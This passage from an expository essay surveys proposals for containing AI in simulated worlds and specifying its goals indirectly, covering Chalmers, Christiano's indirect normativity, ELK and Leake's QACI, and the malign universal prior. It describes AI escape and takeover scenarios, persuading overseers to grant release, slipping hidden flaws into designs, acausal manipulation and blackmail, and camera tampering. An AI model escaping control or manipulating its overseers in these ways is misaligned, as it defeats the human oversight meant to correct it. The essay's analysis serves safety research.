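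The bits form a grid. Physicists narrow the explanations down to two, a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions and a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton. Physicists learn about accelerations from the third grid. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect, because by then they have worked out much of the mechanics of another universe from a handful of still images. The senders are aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. People eventually work out how the aliens think, talk them into providing internet access and take over their world. Between the first conversation and the takeover, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

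Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to inference. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But even under the first limit, twenty bits could in principle single out one possibility among a million, and the pebble world contains far more than twenty bits. The second limit would protect the makers only if their choices were unrelated to who they were or where they lived. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory. This claim is hard to test, but the case against the Newtonian argument doesn't depend on it.

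The story is weaker evidence that the inhabitants would escape. The people in it receive new images every ten years and later talk with the aliens, so they can watch how the aliens respond. Inhabitants of the pebble world could study their surroundings for a million years and form a detailed theory of the makers, but they would never see the makers react to their actions. Under the stricter version, they also couldn't send a persuasive message, however well they understood the people who might read it.

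### Chalmers on leaks in both directions

The philosopher David Chalmers addressed the problem of isolating a simulated AI before the 2016 post. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on a talk he gave that October, lists his rules for developing AI safely: create it in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), give it no input from outside, and go slowly. He was more pessimistic in print, and in *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls a truly leakproof world impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that had no effect on us would be useless to us, and observing its world at all lets information out.

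He thinks the leak matters because people will decide whether to let the AI out. Its makers will probably have a way to connect it to the internet or to a robot body, since many of the benefits would come from that access. An AI that can talk to them might describe all the people it could save from dying in the next few months. Even without talking to anyone, an AI with access to human texts could learn how people think and then behave in whatever way would make an observer release it.

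The makers therefore have to keep information from leaking in as well. They can't do so completely, because the inhabitants can draw conclusions from how the makers designed the world. Chalmers recommends avoiding quirks, and jokes about an "unintelligent design" movement whose members search their world for signs of its creators' weaknesses. One quirk would be hard to avoid if the world were built like a video game, with the AI systems running separately from the simulated physics. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would find no brains, and Chalmers expects them to conclude that mind and matter are different things. The orcs of the pebble world would be in this position, and would have good evidence that part of them was somewhere else.

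Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that wants to leave a virtual world almost certainly will. But he has in mind a world that people watch to decide whether to release what is inside. His argument therefore applies well to the first version of the pebble world, in which people read the full records, but much less to the stricter version, in which they see only two prime factors and have no decision about release to make. He is also more hopeful about early systems at only around human level. The orcs begin at that level, though according to the post, a great many such minds interacting could together amount to a superintelligence.

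### Answers that a program can check

The stricter version works for factoring because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In 2020, researchers needed the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core to factor the 250-digit number RSA-250. A computer can multiply the two factors together in a tiny fraction of a second and quickly confirm that both are prime, regardless of who found them or why.

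A general method for factoring is harder to check. The makers could run it in a sealed computer and multiply out each result, but no number of successes would guarantee that it would work on the next number. They would also have to run a program that the inhabitants had written. One commenter complained that the inhabitants would learn nothing interesting about our world, and the author replied that makers could still pose questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. But to get useful answers about our chemistry or biology, the makers would have to build the relevant laws into the simulated world, and the inhabitants would then know those laws.

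An AGI design is the hardest case because no known program can check that one is safe, and running the design shows only how it behaves during the test. The lack of a check is a problem inside the simulation as well as at the output channel. The pebbles crack open because the laws of the world include a rule that tests for a correct factorisation. To reward the inhabitants for a safe AGI design, the makers would need a rule that identifies one, and writing that rule would already solve much of the problem. A cruder rule would reward any design that satisfied it, safe or not, and after a million years of hunger the inhabitants would probably be very good at satisfying it.

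As on the simulated Earth, the makers could demand a proof along with the design. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that machines could verify proofs of safety regardless of the goals of the AGIs that wrote them. This would be valuable for properties that people can define exactly, such as a program never writing outside its own part of a computer's memory, but people cannot yet define alignment exactly. Chalmers considers an AI with provably benign values an ideal worth aiming for, but thinks it optimistic to expect the first advanced systems to come about that way.

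Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, uses a dialogue to test how far this approach can go. Alice keeps adding restrictions, and Bob looks for ways around them. She first limits the AI's output to a few bits, enough to name the better of two policies for getting the world safely past the arrival of AI. Bob objects that a hostile AI could use even this answer to steer the future towards other hostile AIs. In the end, Alice lets the AI do nothing but prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless for the purpose. He says alignment researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is finding it. If the AI may also propose the theorems, it gets a much richer output channel, through which it could slip a hidden flaw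 into the design of later AIs.

The dialogue also shows why counting the bits in an answer isn't enough to judge whether it is safe. A factor of RSA-250 takes more than 400 bits to write down but is harmless once checked, whereas nobody can check a one-bit answer that chooses between two policies.

Even honest inhabitants would have trouble designing an AGI, because they have never met the people whose values it should serve. They could infer our values only from the factorisations we asked for and our willingness to keep a population hungry to get them. They might do better if Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being would also be moral, because a sealed society could then discover morality without knowing anything about people. Chalmers contrasts Kant's view with David Hume's, that a perfectly rational being could have any values. He leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain.

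The inhabitants could avoid the question of values by designing an AI that reliably pursues whatever goal somebody gives it. The makers could write laws that test such designs on thousands of random goals inside the simulated world and reward success with food. A program can measure that success, but not whether the same AI would behave as well in our world. Somebody would also still have to give the AI the right goal.

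The makers could relax the isolation by sending in books about human life, so that the inhabitants could learn what people care about. The author suggests a similar compromise, in which the inhabitants get more information and we get more help, and accepts that more could go wrong. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for chemistry, since people can test a new drug or material before they rely on it. But for an AGI design, the inhabitants would also learn from the books how to persuade us, and the makers would still have no program to check the design they received.

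## Christiano's goal defined by a simulated person's reflection

Paul Christiano's proposal takes only a goal from the simulated world, rather than an AGI design. The person who chooses the goal is someone the makers know, unlike the orcs of the pebble world. The goal is defined formally, so the makers never run the simulation and instead leave a real AI to reason about what its result would be.

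The proposal comes from Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), a blog post he mostly wrote while visiting Nick Bostrom's research group in Oxford. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's values indirectly instead of listing them. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring the AI to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano wanted a version exact enough to write as mathematics.

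### From a record to a goal

The makers start by choosing a person and recording what goes into their brain and what comes out, perhaps gigabytes of brain scans and other measurements. Call the input at moment *t* In(*t*) and the output Out(*t*). A program fits the record if, given the inputs up to any moment, it returns the output that the person actually produced. The definition of the person is then

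*H* = the shortest program *p* with *p*(In(1), …, In(*t*)) = Out(*t*) for every *t* from 1 to *n*.

The makers couldn't find *H* by search, since there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of just 1,000 bits. But once they fix a programming language and a rule for breaking ties, exactly one program fits the definition. They therefore need only enough data to identify a brain, not the technology to copy one into a computer.

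Next they define an environment, *T*, in which the person can think. It is a virtual room with a terminal, connected to an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and as much running time as the person wants. This part is easy to make exact. Christiano said that the standard mathematical definition of a computer would do, or a description of the programming language Python running without memory limits. The person works in the room until they have decided what the AI should aim for, and enters an answer:

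*U* = the final output of *H* interacting with *T*.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is easy to define, but it has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will ever write it out. A standard formula estimates its size to within about one part in 10³⁰, but nobody can do better than guess whether it is odd or even. Christiano's proposal works only if the important facts about *U* are more like the number's size than like whether it is odd or even.

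### What the AI would maximise

The usual summary is that *U* is a utility function that scores each possible world, say between 0 and 1. The AI doesn't know the function, so it weights each score an option might get by its probability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI could cure a disease, and thinks there is a 95% chance that the person in the room would score the result 0.9 and a 5% chance of 0.5, for an expected score of 0.88. Suppose it could also replace humanity with creatures that are happy in jars, and thinks there is a 2% chance that the person would score this 1 and a 98% chance of 0, for an expected score of 0.02. The AI would cure the disease, even though it had never computed *U*.

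In the discussion of his post on LessWrong, Christiano said that in his own version the person would probably output a single number, which the AI would then try to make as high as possible. Mathematics already fixes this number, but it still depends on what the AI does, because the person has unlimited computing power and can simulate the AI and our world, see how the AI behaves, and choose the number accordingly. This gives the AI a reason to behave well. Christiano hoped that this would let the person control the AI in detail, for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different kind of agent. One commenter doubted that the person could do all this from inside the room, because learning about the world takes observations, and questioned why a single real number should be enough to express what people value.

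### The "not terrible" bar

Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats or restrictions. Goals like "make people smile" clearly fail this test. *U* seems to pass it because a person with unlimited time would presumably notice what was wrong with wiring faces into smiles. The AI would also not need a full theory of ethics to avoid the worst mistakes. Christiano argued that if it can reason about *U* at least as well as we can, it will avoid whatever we already suspect *U* would count as bad, such as torturing people.

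Christiano was clear that the proposal did not adequately solve the problem of controlling AI. When he introduced it on LessWrong, he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He thought the proposal's precision was useful because people could now state their objections concretely. He also thought that people under threat of catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and leave as much of the philosophy as they could to someone with more time.

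As one commenter pointed out, the makers could write Christiano's goal directly into an AI on weak hardware, which would have to reason about the simulated person but never run the simulation. They would still need an AI that reliably pursues a formal goal. Another commenter compared the proposal to fixing global warming by building a city on the Moon and having its residents work on the problem, but that comparison would be fair only if someone had to run the simulation.

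### Whether the shortest program is the person

The definition of *H* assumes that the shortest program that fits the record is, in effect, the person. For a small record this may well be false. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, while a human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. A program that listed them all would be much longer than one that stored the recorded outputs in a table. At one bit per synapse, the person would have to produce more than about 12 terabytes of output, with no simpler way to reproduce it, before the program listing the synapses became the shortest.

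The shortest description of a brain needn't list its synapses, however. A program could instead contain the laws of physics, the starting state of the universe and directions for finding one person in it. That might be quite short, although if physics involves chance, the program would also have to record how the relevant chance events turned out. But such a program predicts what the recording equipment registered, which may differ slightly from what the person would do. If the recording stopped on a Friday afternoon, the program might correctly predict that nothing was recorded after that, and the definition would give the makers a person who falls silent on entering the room. The program could also be hostile. Any definition based on the simplest explanation of some data carries this danger, which has received more attention in connection with QACI.

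Some people worried that minds are too fragile for this method, since a slightly damaged copy of a brain might be useless. Christiano thought that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if small errors in a model soon lead to bad predictions, the data will quickly rule out faulty models. This is a good answer for models that are wrong about the recorded months, but *H* also has to be right about the next ten thousand years in a virtual room, and the argument doesn't help with models that are wrong only about those years.

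Christiano later played down the method of finding a person from a record, saying that other ideas had mostly superseded it and that it had probably never been necessary. He considered it more important to work out someone's values by asking what they would decide in a favourable environment, which was the other half of the proposal.

### A person alone with an unlimited computer

One LessWrong commenter asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and locked in a box for the rest of his life to answer an obvious moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or resentful enough to give the wrong answer out of spite. The simulation's makers couldn't just remove boredom and resentment from his brain. Entertainment might distract him or change his values. If the simulation ended when he answered, he might think mainly about his approaching death.

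Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would not have to live like a prisoner. They would probably first make themselves a very pleasant place to work and then find colleagues, who could be copies of themselves, simulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. He also worried that anybody who found an infinitely powerful computer in their room would realise that they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

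The same computer creates temptations. A critic suggested that someone might start by simulating an attractive companion, go further from there, and put off the real work forever. Small early choices about the room could also have large effects on the person's character later. Another commenter thought it was far too hard for one person to found a productive society of simulated people while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Getting colleagues from a simulated Earth is also morally troubling, because that Earth would contain all of history's suffering and its people would be as real as anyone to the person in the room, so a decent person might refuse. The makers could avoid part of this problem by recording twenty people instead of one and defining a room with all of them in it.

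The makers would also have to decide what happens if no answer ever comes. If the person accidentally starts a program that never stops, the person waits forever and *U* is left undefined. A time limit of a million years on each ordinary command would catch most accidents. But Christiano wanted the person eventually to be able to run programs for any length of time, and no fixed limit allows that. A commenter suggested giving the imaginary computer an instruction that reveals in one step whether a program will ever stop. No real computer can do this for every program, but *T* only has to be defined, not built. The makers could deal with procrastination more simply by setting *U* to zero if the person hasn't answered after some enormous number of steps.

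*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that choices like these are really ethical choices. Its author gets less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but people care about each other partly because they can suffer, which is a reason to include it. This objection only partly applies because nobody decides what goes into *H*. If hunger affects how the recorded person thinks, the shortest fitting program should include that effect. But the makers do decide what signals the room sends to the person's brain, including whether it ever reports an empty stomach, so they face the same question when designing *T*. They must also choose whom to record and how long to let them think, and the author doubts that anyone has useful intuitions about how long that should be.

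Christiano would let the reflection go on until one would expect the person's views to have settled. The blog post accepts that they might settle, but not necessarily on the right answer. A person who keeps improving their ethics could end up with a slightly wrong function, *U*′, just as a climber who always walks uphill can end up on a small hill. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises hard for it, so a world that is best according to *U*′ could be terrible according to the right function. The correct values might instead be so clear that everyone recognises them wherever their reflection has stopped, which is roughly Morphism's view, but the blog post argues against staking the future on this.

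*On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about this way of defining value in general, argues that even if the reflection went perfectly, a person's hypothetical selves would have authority over what that person should value only if the person chose to grant it. On this view, makers who consulted *U* would be choosing to give it authority rather than discovering their values, and they could reasonably choose otherwise if they disliked what it implied. An AI that maximises *U* without restrictions leaves them no such option.

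Another commenter suggested that people's real values might be largely selfish. The simulated people might discover this after long reflection and direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological people outside. The commenter noted that other indirect methods would have the same problem, because it's hard to define a selfish value so that it refers to the right self.

### Wei Dai's objection

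In the same LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai asked whether the AI could influence the person choosing its goal. No signal can travel from our world into a mathematical definition, but the person in the room may predict the AI's behaviour in order to choose a good goal. For example, they might simulate the AI under several candidate goals and plan to output whichever one leads to the best world. An AI that foresees this could adopt a policy of helping only if its goal is trivially easy to satisfy. The person would see that policy in every simulation and might give in by choosing such a goal. Wei Dai called this acausal control, meaning control without cause and effect. On further thought, he considered it a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

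One commenter replied that the AI can control only people who listen to it. The commenter called this a reverse AI box problem, in which the people inside the box must avoid letting the AI in. They should take no input and not simulate the AI while they settle on their answer. They would need the same caution about any other dangerous AI that their unlimited computer could run, so Wei Dai's objection adds no new problem. He seems to have accepted this.

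Christiano replied that the simulated people do let the AI in once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control it. His version of the goal requires this, since a person who outputs a single number has to look at the AI's behaviour to know what number to give. The commenter who had described the reverse box proposed that the AI should be able to affect the final number but not the people who decide how to calculate it. They would first write the rule for scoring the AI without looking at the AI, and only then run the rule on its behaviour. Another participant thought the simulated people might drop even this precaution once they had enough theory to study the AI safely.

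If *U* is a function of worlds, the person can score each world without asking what the AI would do, which removes most of the opportunity for influence. But the makers must then decide in advance what counts as a description of a world, which they don't have to do if *U* is a single number, as in Christiano's proposal. Christiano later used a function of worlds in *Indirect decision theory*, where *U*(*w*) is how good he would judge the world *w* to be after idealised reflection. He still thought people might be able to leave decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, to an AI as well.

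The arrangement can also be seen as a trade. The AI, which cares only about what happens in an abstract computation, makes our world a good one. In return, the people in that computation, who care about our world but can't act in it, output a high number. On this view, Wei Dai's objection is that the AI might bargain better than the people do.

A later LessWrong post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, announced a new objection, called X, but didn't describe it because it involved "basilisks", a subject the site had banned. Basilisks are arguments in which merely thinking about a powerful agent gives that agent a reason to threaten you. According to the post, Christiano agreed that X was serious. The replies make it fairly clear that X is about blackmail. One reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, says that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take control of any AI whose makers hadn't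 planned for it, whether or not they had specified its goal indirectly. Another commenter argued that the people in the room could notice any problem that we can notice now, and refuse to bargain until they knew how. He was more worried that the AI outside would lose such a contest and effectively abandon the goal. We can't judge an argument that its inventor kept private, but the worry about the AI outside seems stronger, since the AI, unlike the people in the room, can't take as long as it likes to prepare.

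### Whether an AI could reason about its goal

Christiano's case for the "not terrible" bar depends on the AI being able to work out at least what we can about *U*. A commenter tested this with a small change to the definition, in which the makers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the recorded brain data. The hash is a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition of *H* now begins with an instruction to try every possible record until one matches the hash. *U* is the same number as before, and we can still say that it probably counts torture as bad, because we know where the hash came from. But an AI that has only the formula can't work out that the formula is about a human being, so it might not be able to follow reasoning that is easy for us.

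Christiano replied that the AI could borrow our understanding. It would see that people are good at predicting other people, and could copy their methods or ask them. The commenter answered that to copy the methods, the AI would first need a usable model of a person, which seemed implausible with the computing power it would have at the start. Asking would be no easier, since nobody knows how to state formally what "torture" means. The AI would be better off with the original data than with the hash, but perhaps not by much. It would have to realise that a huge file of measurements describes one of the creatures it observes, and that these creatures therefore know something about its goal.

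Until it realised this, it would have a goal it couldn't interpret and the usual reasons to gather resources. One commenter feared that such an AI might take apart the world to build computers for calculating *U*, and only then discover that *U* would have wanted the world kept. Another thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also see that it should do so without destroying it, and worried more that the AI would never manage to do anything at all. The first outcome is much worse, and it could happen if an AI became good at engineering before it understood people.

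### The 2021 reformulation

Christiano returned to the idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. The report is about an AI that predicts what cameras will show after a given action. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The AI may "know" about the tampering, in the sense that its predictions depend on it, and the research problem is to train it to report such facts. The section on indirect normativity discusses how the AI's makers could use its answers to choose between actions if this problem were solved.

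Simply asking the AI how good an action's consequences would be won't work, because the training would make it answer clear questions that people can understand, and a judgement about the whole future is not one of them. The new definition therefore divides the judgement into steps. A person today considers possible near-term futures and picks one whose inhabitants they would trust to judge better than they can themselves. Somebody in that future does the same, and so on. The last person in the chain, written *H*_limit, judges the outcome. The AI has to predict what all these people would say, but they live in ordinary future worlds, protected by an AI, rather than in a virtual room.

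In a discussion of the report, Christiano explained the change. The 2012 version aimed to define utility precisely, with code that would output its value if run for long enough. His main concern, which he credited to the person asking, was that an AI able to gain power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the definition relied on hypothetical people so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions. The new version uses easy predictions about people, and predictions about the future that an AI would need anyway to seek power. An AI that can't make these predictions probably can't take over either. He also hoped that nobody in the chain could tell their situation from real life, so nobody would think they were among those responsible for choosing the utility function.

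The change of method fits a change in what ARC wanted from AI. In the forum discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a member of the project says the aim is to give people time and safety to decide what they value, while the AI keeps their options open. The member adds that every proposal they had seen for replacing that process seemed really bad. A chain of people who go on living and arguing in the real world is closer to this aim than one person thinking in a room, although those people may still choose to delegate questions to a simulation.

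The person who had asked Christiano for his reasons was not fully satisfied, because the chain might lead to somebody in a very unlikely future, while an AI can gain power by predicting only likely futures. Christiano answered that he had in mind people very similar to those who would actually exist, and that the AI would reason about them in general terms without predicting their exact words.

A harder question was how *H*_limit, who is busy with their own life, could give an opinion on what the AI should do today. The makers could define a copy of *H*_limit in a virtual room and explain the situation, but the copy would then know that it wasn't in the real world, which the new version was supposed to avoid. Christiano preferred to ask people only what they wanted for their own future, much as they would give instructions to their AI. If the AI in that future couldn't provide what they wanted,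 perhaps because it hadn't gathered enough resources years before, the real AI would give that future a low score and choose a different one.

This works only while people don't know that a bad report counts against their own world. Once they knew, someone who regretted their AI's early mistakes might claim to be happy with it, because telling the truth would mean their world never came to exist. People might look for any sign that a possible future was theirs and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then lose its incentive to gather the resources it needs to protect them, because every future would get a good report whatever the AI had done. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this. He thought that many other ways of defining values had the same problem in a worse form, and that the rest seemed to escape it only because they were very vague about what "values" means.

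## QACI: a goal defined by a past researcher's answers

Like Christiano's 2012 proposal, Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, defines an AI's goal by what a person would decide after long reflection. That person is a researcher who knows the whole plan, unlike the people in Christiano's later chain, who can't tell that an AI's goal depends on them. The researcher spends about a week in their own office instead of a virtual room, and the definition changes nothing in their world except the contents of one file.

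The makers have a computer fill the file with several gigabytes of random data, and the researcher opens it. If the file contained a question, the researcher would spend the week working on it and save an answer in a second file. Because it contains only noise, the researcher can close it and do nothing more. The makers later start an AI whose formal goal is defined as whatever the second file would have contained after that week if the first had held a request for a goal instead of noise.

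The week lies in the past so that the AI can't manipulate the person whose answers define its goal. An AI that took instructions from a living person could make its job easier by manipulating them, but it can't reach someone whose week ended before it existed. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between anime characters, considers the worry that relying on one person's answers would fix that person's values forever. Leake answers that a reasonable person would ask for a world where people can go on reflecting and choose their own values, not demand that everyone watch the most popular TV show of 2023.

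### Finding a file in a model of physics

The definition has to pick out the file without using words like "file" or "researcher", which have no mathematical meaning. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023), Leake and Persson use the random data to locate the file. Several gigabytes of random data are very unlikely to occur twice by chance, so they can identify one computer at one moment.

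In simplified notation, let ω be the complete state of the world at that moment and *q* the contents of the question file. A location for the file is a pair of programs, *f* and *g*, with

*f*(ω) = (*q*, τ) and *g*(*q*, τ) = ω.

The program *f* separates the world into the file and τ, which is everything else, and *g* puts them back together. To ask a different question, one gives *g* another text of the same length, *q*′, and gets a changed world:

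ω′ = *g*(*q*′, τ).

*f* must find *q*′ again when applied to ω′. As a toy example, suppose the whole world is the 12 bits 0110 1011 0010, and the file is the middle four. Then *q* is 1011, τ is the other eight bits, and *g*(0000, τ) is 0110 0000 0010. In reality, *f* would have to read the file from the particles in a computer's memory.

Many pairs of programs might pass this test, so each gets a weight, roughly

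*w*(*f*, *g*) = 2^(−length of *f* and *g*) × average over *q*′ of (past shared by ω and ω′ ÷ running time).

The length matters because a program could treat some other part of memory as the noise, but only by including a list of corrections as long as the file. For a one-gigabyte file, that adds about 8 billion bits to the program, and each bit halves its weight. The shared past lowers the weight of programs that change the file by rewriting history, for instance by putting a different researcher at the desk. The running time lowers the weight of programs that do enormous calculations first.

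The next step is to run physics forward from ω′ and search for the answer. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so without an identifying mark the search might return whatever string is easiest to find, such as a row of zeros. The researcher therefore attaches a signature, a code calculated from the answer's text. Leake and Persson want a code that is feasible for the researcher to calculate but not for the AI or the search programs. They suggest using a quantum computer for the signature and running the AI only on ordinary computers, but they don't have a finished method. If several later moments contain a signed answer, the definition takes the nearest one, because an AI launched afterwards might fill the future with forgeries.

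Two more files help to identify our world. The makers create one before the question file and the other between the question file and the AI's launch. These files might hold Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's code and an explanation of the plan.

The makers don't have to supply the laws of physics, because the formalisation considers every starting state of a universal quantum computer and assumes that at least one reproduces our physics. It gives simpler states more weight. It also gives later moments less weight, in proportion to 1/*n*² after *n* steps of computation. Leake rejects halving the weight at every step, which would leave about 10⁻³⁰¹ after only 1,000 steps, compared with 10⁻⁶ under the 1/*n*² rule.

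The AI's goal is then to choose the action *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × P(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*a*), summed over all *h* and *u*.

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the physics and the location of the files. The researcher's answer is a function *u* that gives each possible action a number. For each *h*, the probabilities P(*u* | *h*) add up to 1, so a hypothesis doesn't lose weight because its answer is hard to find.

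### A two-step chain

The researcher can answer with a mathematical expression that contains another question, so they are not expected to solve alignment in a week.

Write *Q*(*x*) for the answer that the researcher would most probably have saved if the question file had held the text *x*. Write eval(*r*) for the value of the text *r* when read as mathematics. The AI's goal is

*U* = eval(*Q*(*x*₀)), where *x*₀ is "Return a good scoring of actions."

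Suppose the researcher spends the week on this and decides that a good action must leave people in control of their future, but can't yet define "control". Instead of saving a bad answer, the researcher saves the expression

*r*₁ = "eval(*Q*(*x*₁))", where *x*₁ is "Notes so far: people must keep control of their future. Define control."

To evaluate *r*₁, one goes back to the start of the same week and puts *x*₁ in the question file. The researcher reads the notes with no memory of having written them, spends the week on the definition, and saves a complete formula, *r*₂. Substituting each answer into the line before gives

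*U* = eval(*r*₁) = eval(*Q*(*x*₁)) = eval(*r*₂).

If the AI could choose among only three actions, *r*₂ might give them 0.9, 0.4 and 0, and the AI should take the first. The AI never sees *r*₁ or *r*₂, so it has to estimate them from what it knows about the researcher, as it would with Christiano's *U*.

The chain contains two weeks of research, although both take place in the same calendar week. A chain of 520 steps would contain ten years of research. The expressions can also include calculations, such as "*Q*(the result of running this program)". The researcher then starts the next step with a result that might have taken a real computer longer than the age of the universe to produce. The person in Christiano's proposal got the same benefit from the unlimited computer in the room.

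### Hostile programs in the universal prior

The search for the files depends on the universal prior, a probability distribution that gives shorter programs more weight. A program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), and the probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it:

P(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over every *p* that prints *x*.

A program 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight. Running time does not affect the weight, so a short program can have a high weight even if it computes the entire history of a universe.

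Christiano argued in 2016 that this makes the prior unsafe to use, and Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). (The Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior.) Some short programs describe simple universes where intelligent beings evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a fixed rule. He guesses that about 16 bytes might be enough for the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read out one cell at regular intervals. The beings might work out that somebody elsewhere uses the universal prior to make predictions, and that the cell's contents affect those predictions. They could simulate that person's world and set the cell to match what the person observes. Once the person relied on the prior for an important decision, the beings could set the cell to whatever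 served their own aims.

A program that predicts correctly and then turns hostile need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the beings think of the betrayal themselves and nobody has to write it into the program.

An honest program needs *L* bits to describe our physics and *D* bits to say where in our universe the observations come from. A hostile program needs *H* bits to describe its own universe. Its beings then have to find us among everyone they could simulate, but they save some bits, *s*, because they can ignore places where nobody is making an important decision. In this simplified account, the hostile program is the shorter one if

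*H* + *L* + *D* − *s* < *L* + *D*, or *H* < *s*.

Xu's figures don't settle whether the hostile program would win. He thinks the beings could gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on people whose version of the prior favours them, and another factor of 1,000 by concentrating on important decisions. Together these factors amount to only 30 to 40 bits, while describing his 16-byte universe takes 128. But he guesses that describing the circumstances of such a decision takes at least a megabyte, or 8 million bits. If the beings could save even a ten-thousandth of that, the hostile program would win easily.

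Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument, but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior doesn't assume that the observer is part of the world. Under the prior, the observations could come from the middle of a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a thinking being's sensors. The hostile beings' program needs almost no extra bits for this, since they only want to influence those who make decisions. Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about universes they will never visit. Their program also loses weight each time they could have interfered but didn't. Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The writer nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused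 about the "malign universal prior" argument* (2024), says the argument never made sense, and *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of the debate, lists posts on both sides.

### Why the search for the files is exposed

QACI seems more vulnerable to hostile programs than an ordinary forecast is, because the counterfactual answer never exists and so no observation can show that a program got it wrong. A hostile program that predicts the weather, by contrast, has to be right every day until it strikes. The post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* begins with a similar case, in which people use the prior to predict what someone will say after thinking in a sealed room for a year, though that prediction can be checked once the person comes out.

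Hostile beings could influence the goal by simulating the researcher's office in their own universe, with an answer that they wrote. They might also live inside *f* or *g*, since those can be any programs. Leake's earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, says that the definition samples from the set of all programs in several places, each of which leaves room for "demons". The later formalisation offers some protection by penalising slow programs and late moments. If a hostile universe took a million times as many steps as ours to reach the researcher's week, the 1/*n*² rule would cut its weight by a factor of 10¹², enough to cancel the larger of Xu's two estimates of what the beings gain.

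Other attackers could live in our own universe. Forging several gigabytes of noise by trial and error is hopeless, since a single gigabyte has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible values. But on the many-worlds view of quantum physics, an alien AI could generate a random file and so produce every possible file, each in a different branch, including an exact copy of the question file. The branch with the copy would have very little weight, but Leake doesn't know whether this is enough protection and asks for help from someone who knows more physics.

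Leake distinguishes such attacks from accidental errors, where the search picks out a random place unrelated to the researcher. Suppose the researcher would score a good action 0.9 and a bad one 0.2, but 40% of the weight falls on random places, where both actions score 0.5 on average. The good action wins, 0.74 to 0.32. If an attacker controls that 40% instead, and scores the good action 0 and the bad one 1, the good action wins by only 0.54 to 0.52. If the attacker's share rises to 45%, the bad action wins. Leake and Persson therefore consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule that reduces what an attacker can gain from threats. This might help against attackers who make threats, but it doesn't stop one who has most of the weight.

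In *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake suggests a more radical response, which is to avoid priors over programs and start from the researcher's beliefs. The researcher would write down claims such as "if you ask me to repeat a text, there is a 90% chance that I will", and the AI would infer the rest by assuming that the researcher is fairly consistent. Leake calls most of the mathematics "pseudomath" and notes that adding rules of inference weighted by their simplicity might bring the original problem back. A commenter asked whether the method would fail if the researcher's claims contained unnoticed errors.

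### A week in the modern world

Even if the search finds the right office, somebody else might launch an unaligned AI during the week, before the researcher saves an answer. That AI could discover what the file is for, take over the computer and sign an answer of its own. The makers know that the real week passed safely, and a different text in one office shouldn't affect a distant AI company much. But small changes grow, and a long chain repeats the week thousands of times. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 each time, a chain of 5,200 weeks (a century of research) would have about a 41% chance of at least one such launch. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem. In an earlier discussion, Leake hoped that it would never happen and doubted that having many researchers check each other would help, since the AI could manipulate them too.

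Ordinary accidents are easier to handle. If a truck hits the researcher on the way to lunch, for example, the chain has no next step. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per week, a single chain would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,200 weeks, or about a century. Leake's solution is to have each answer start several new weeks with slightly different questions, and to send all their results to the next stage. With three independent copies at each stage, the chain breaks only if all three fail in the same stage, which lowers the risk over the century to about 1 in 200,000.

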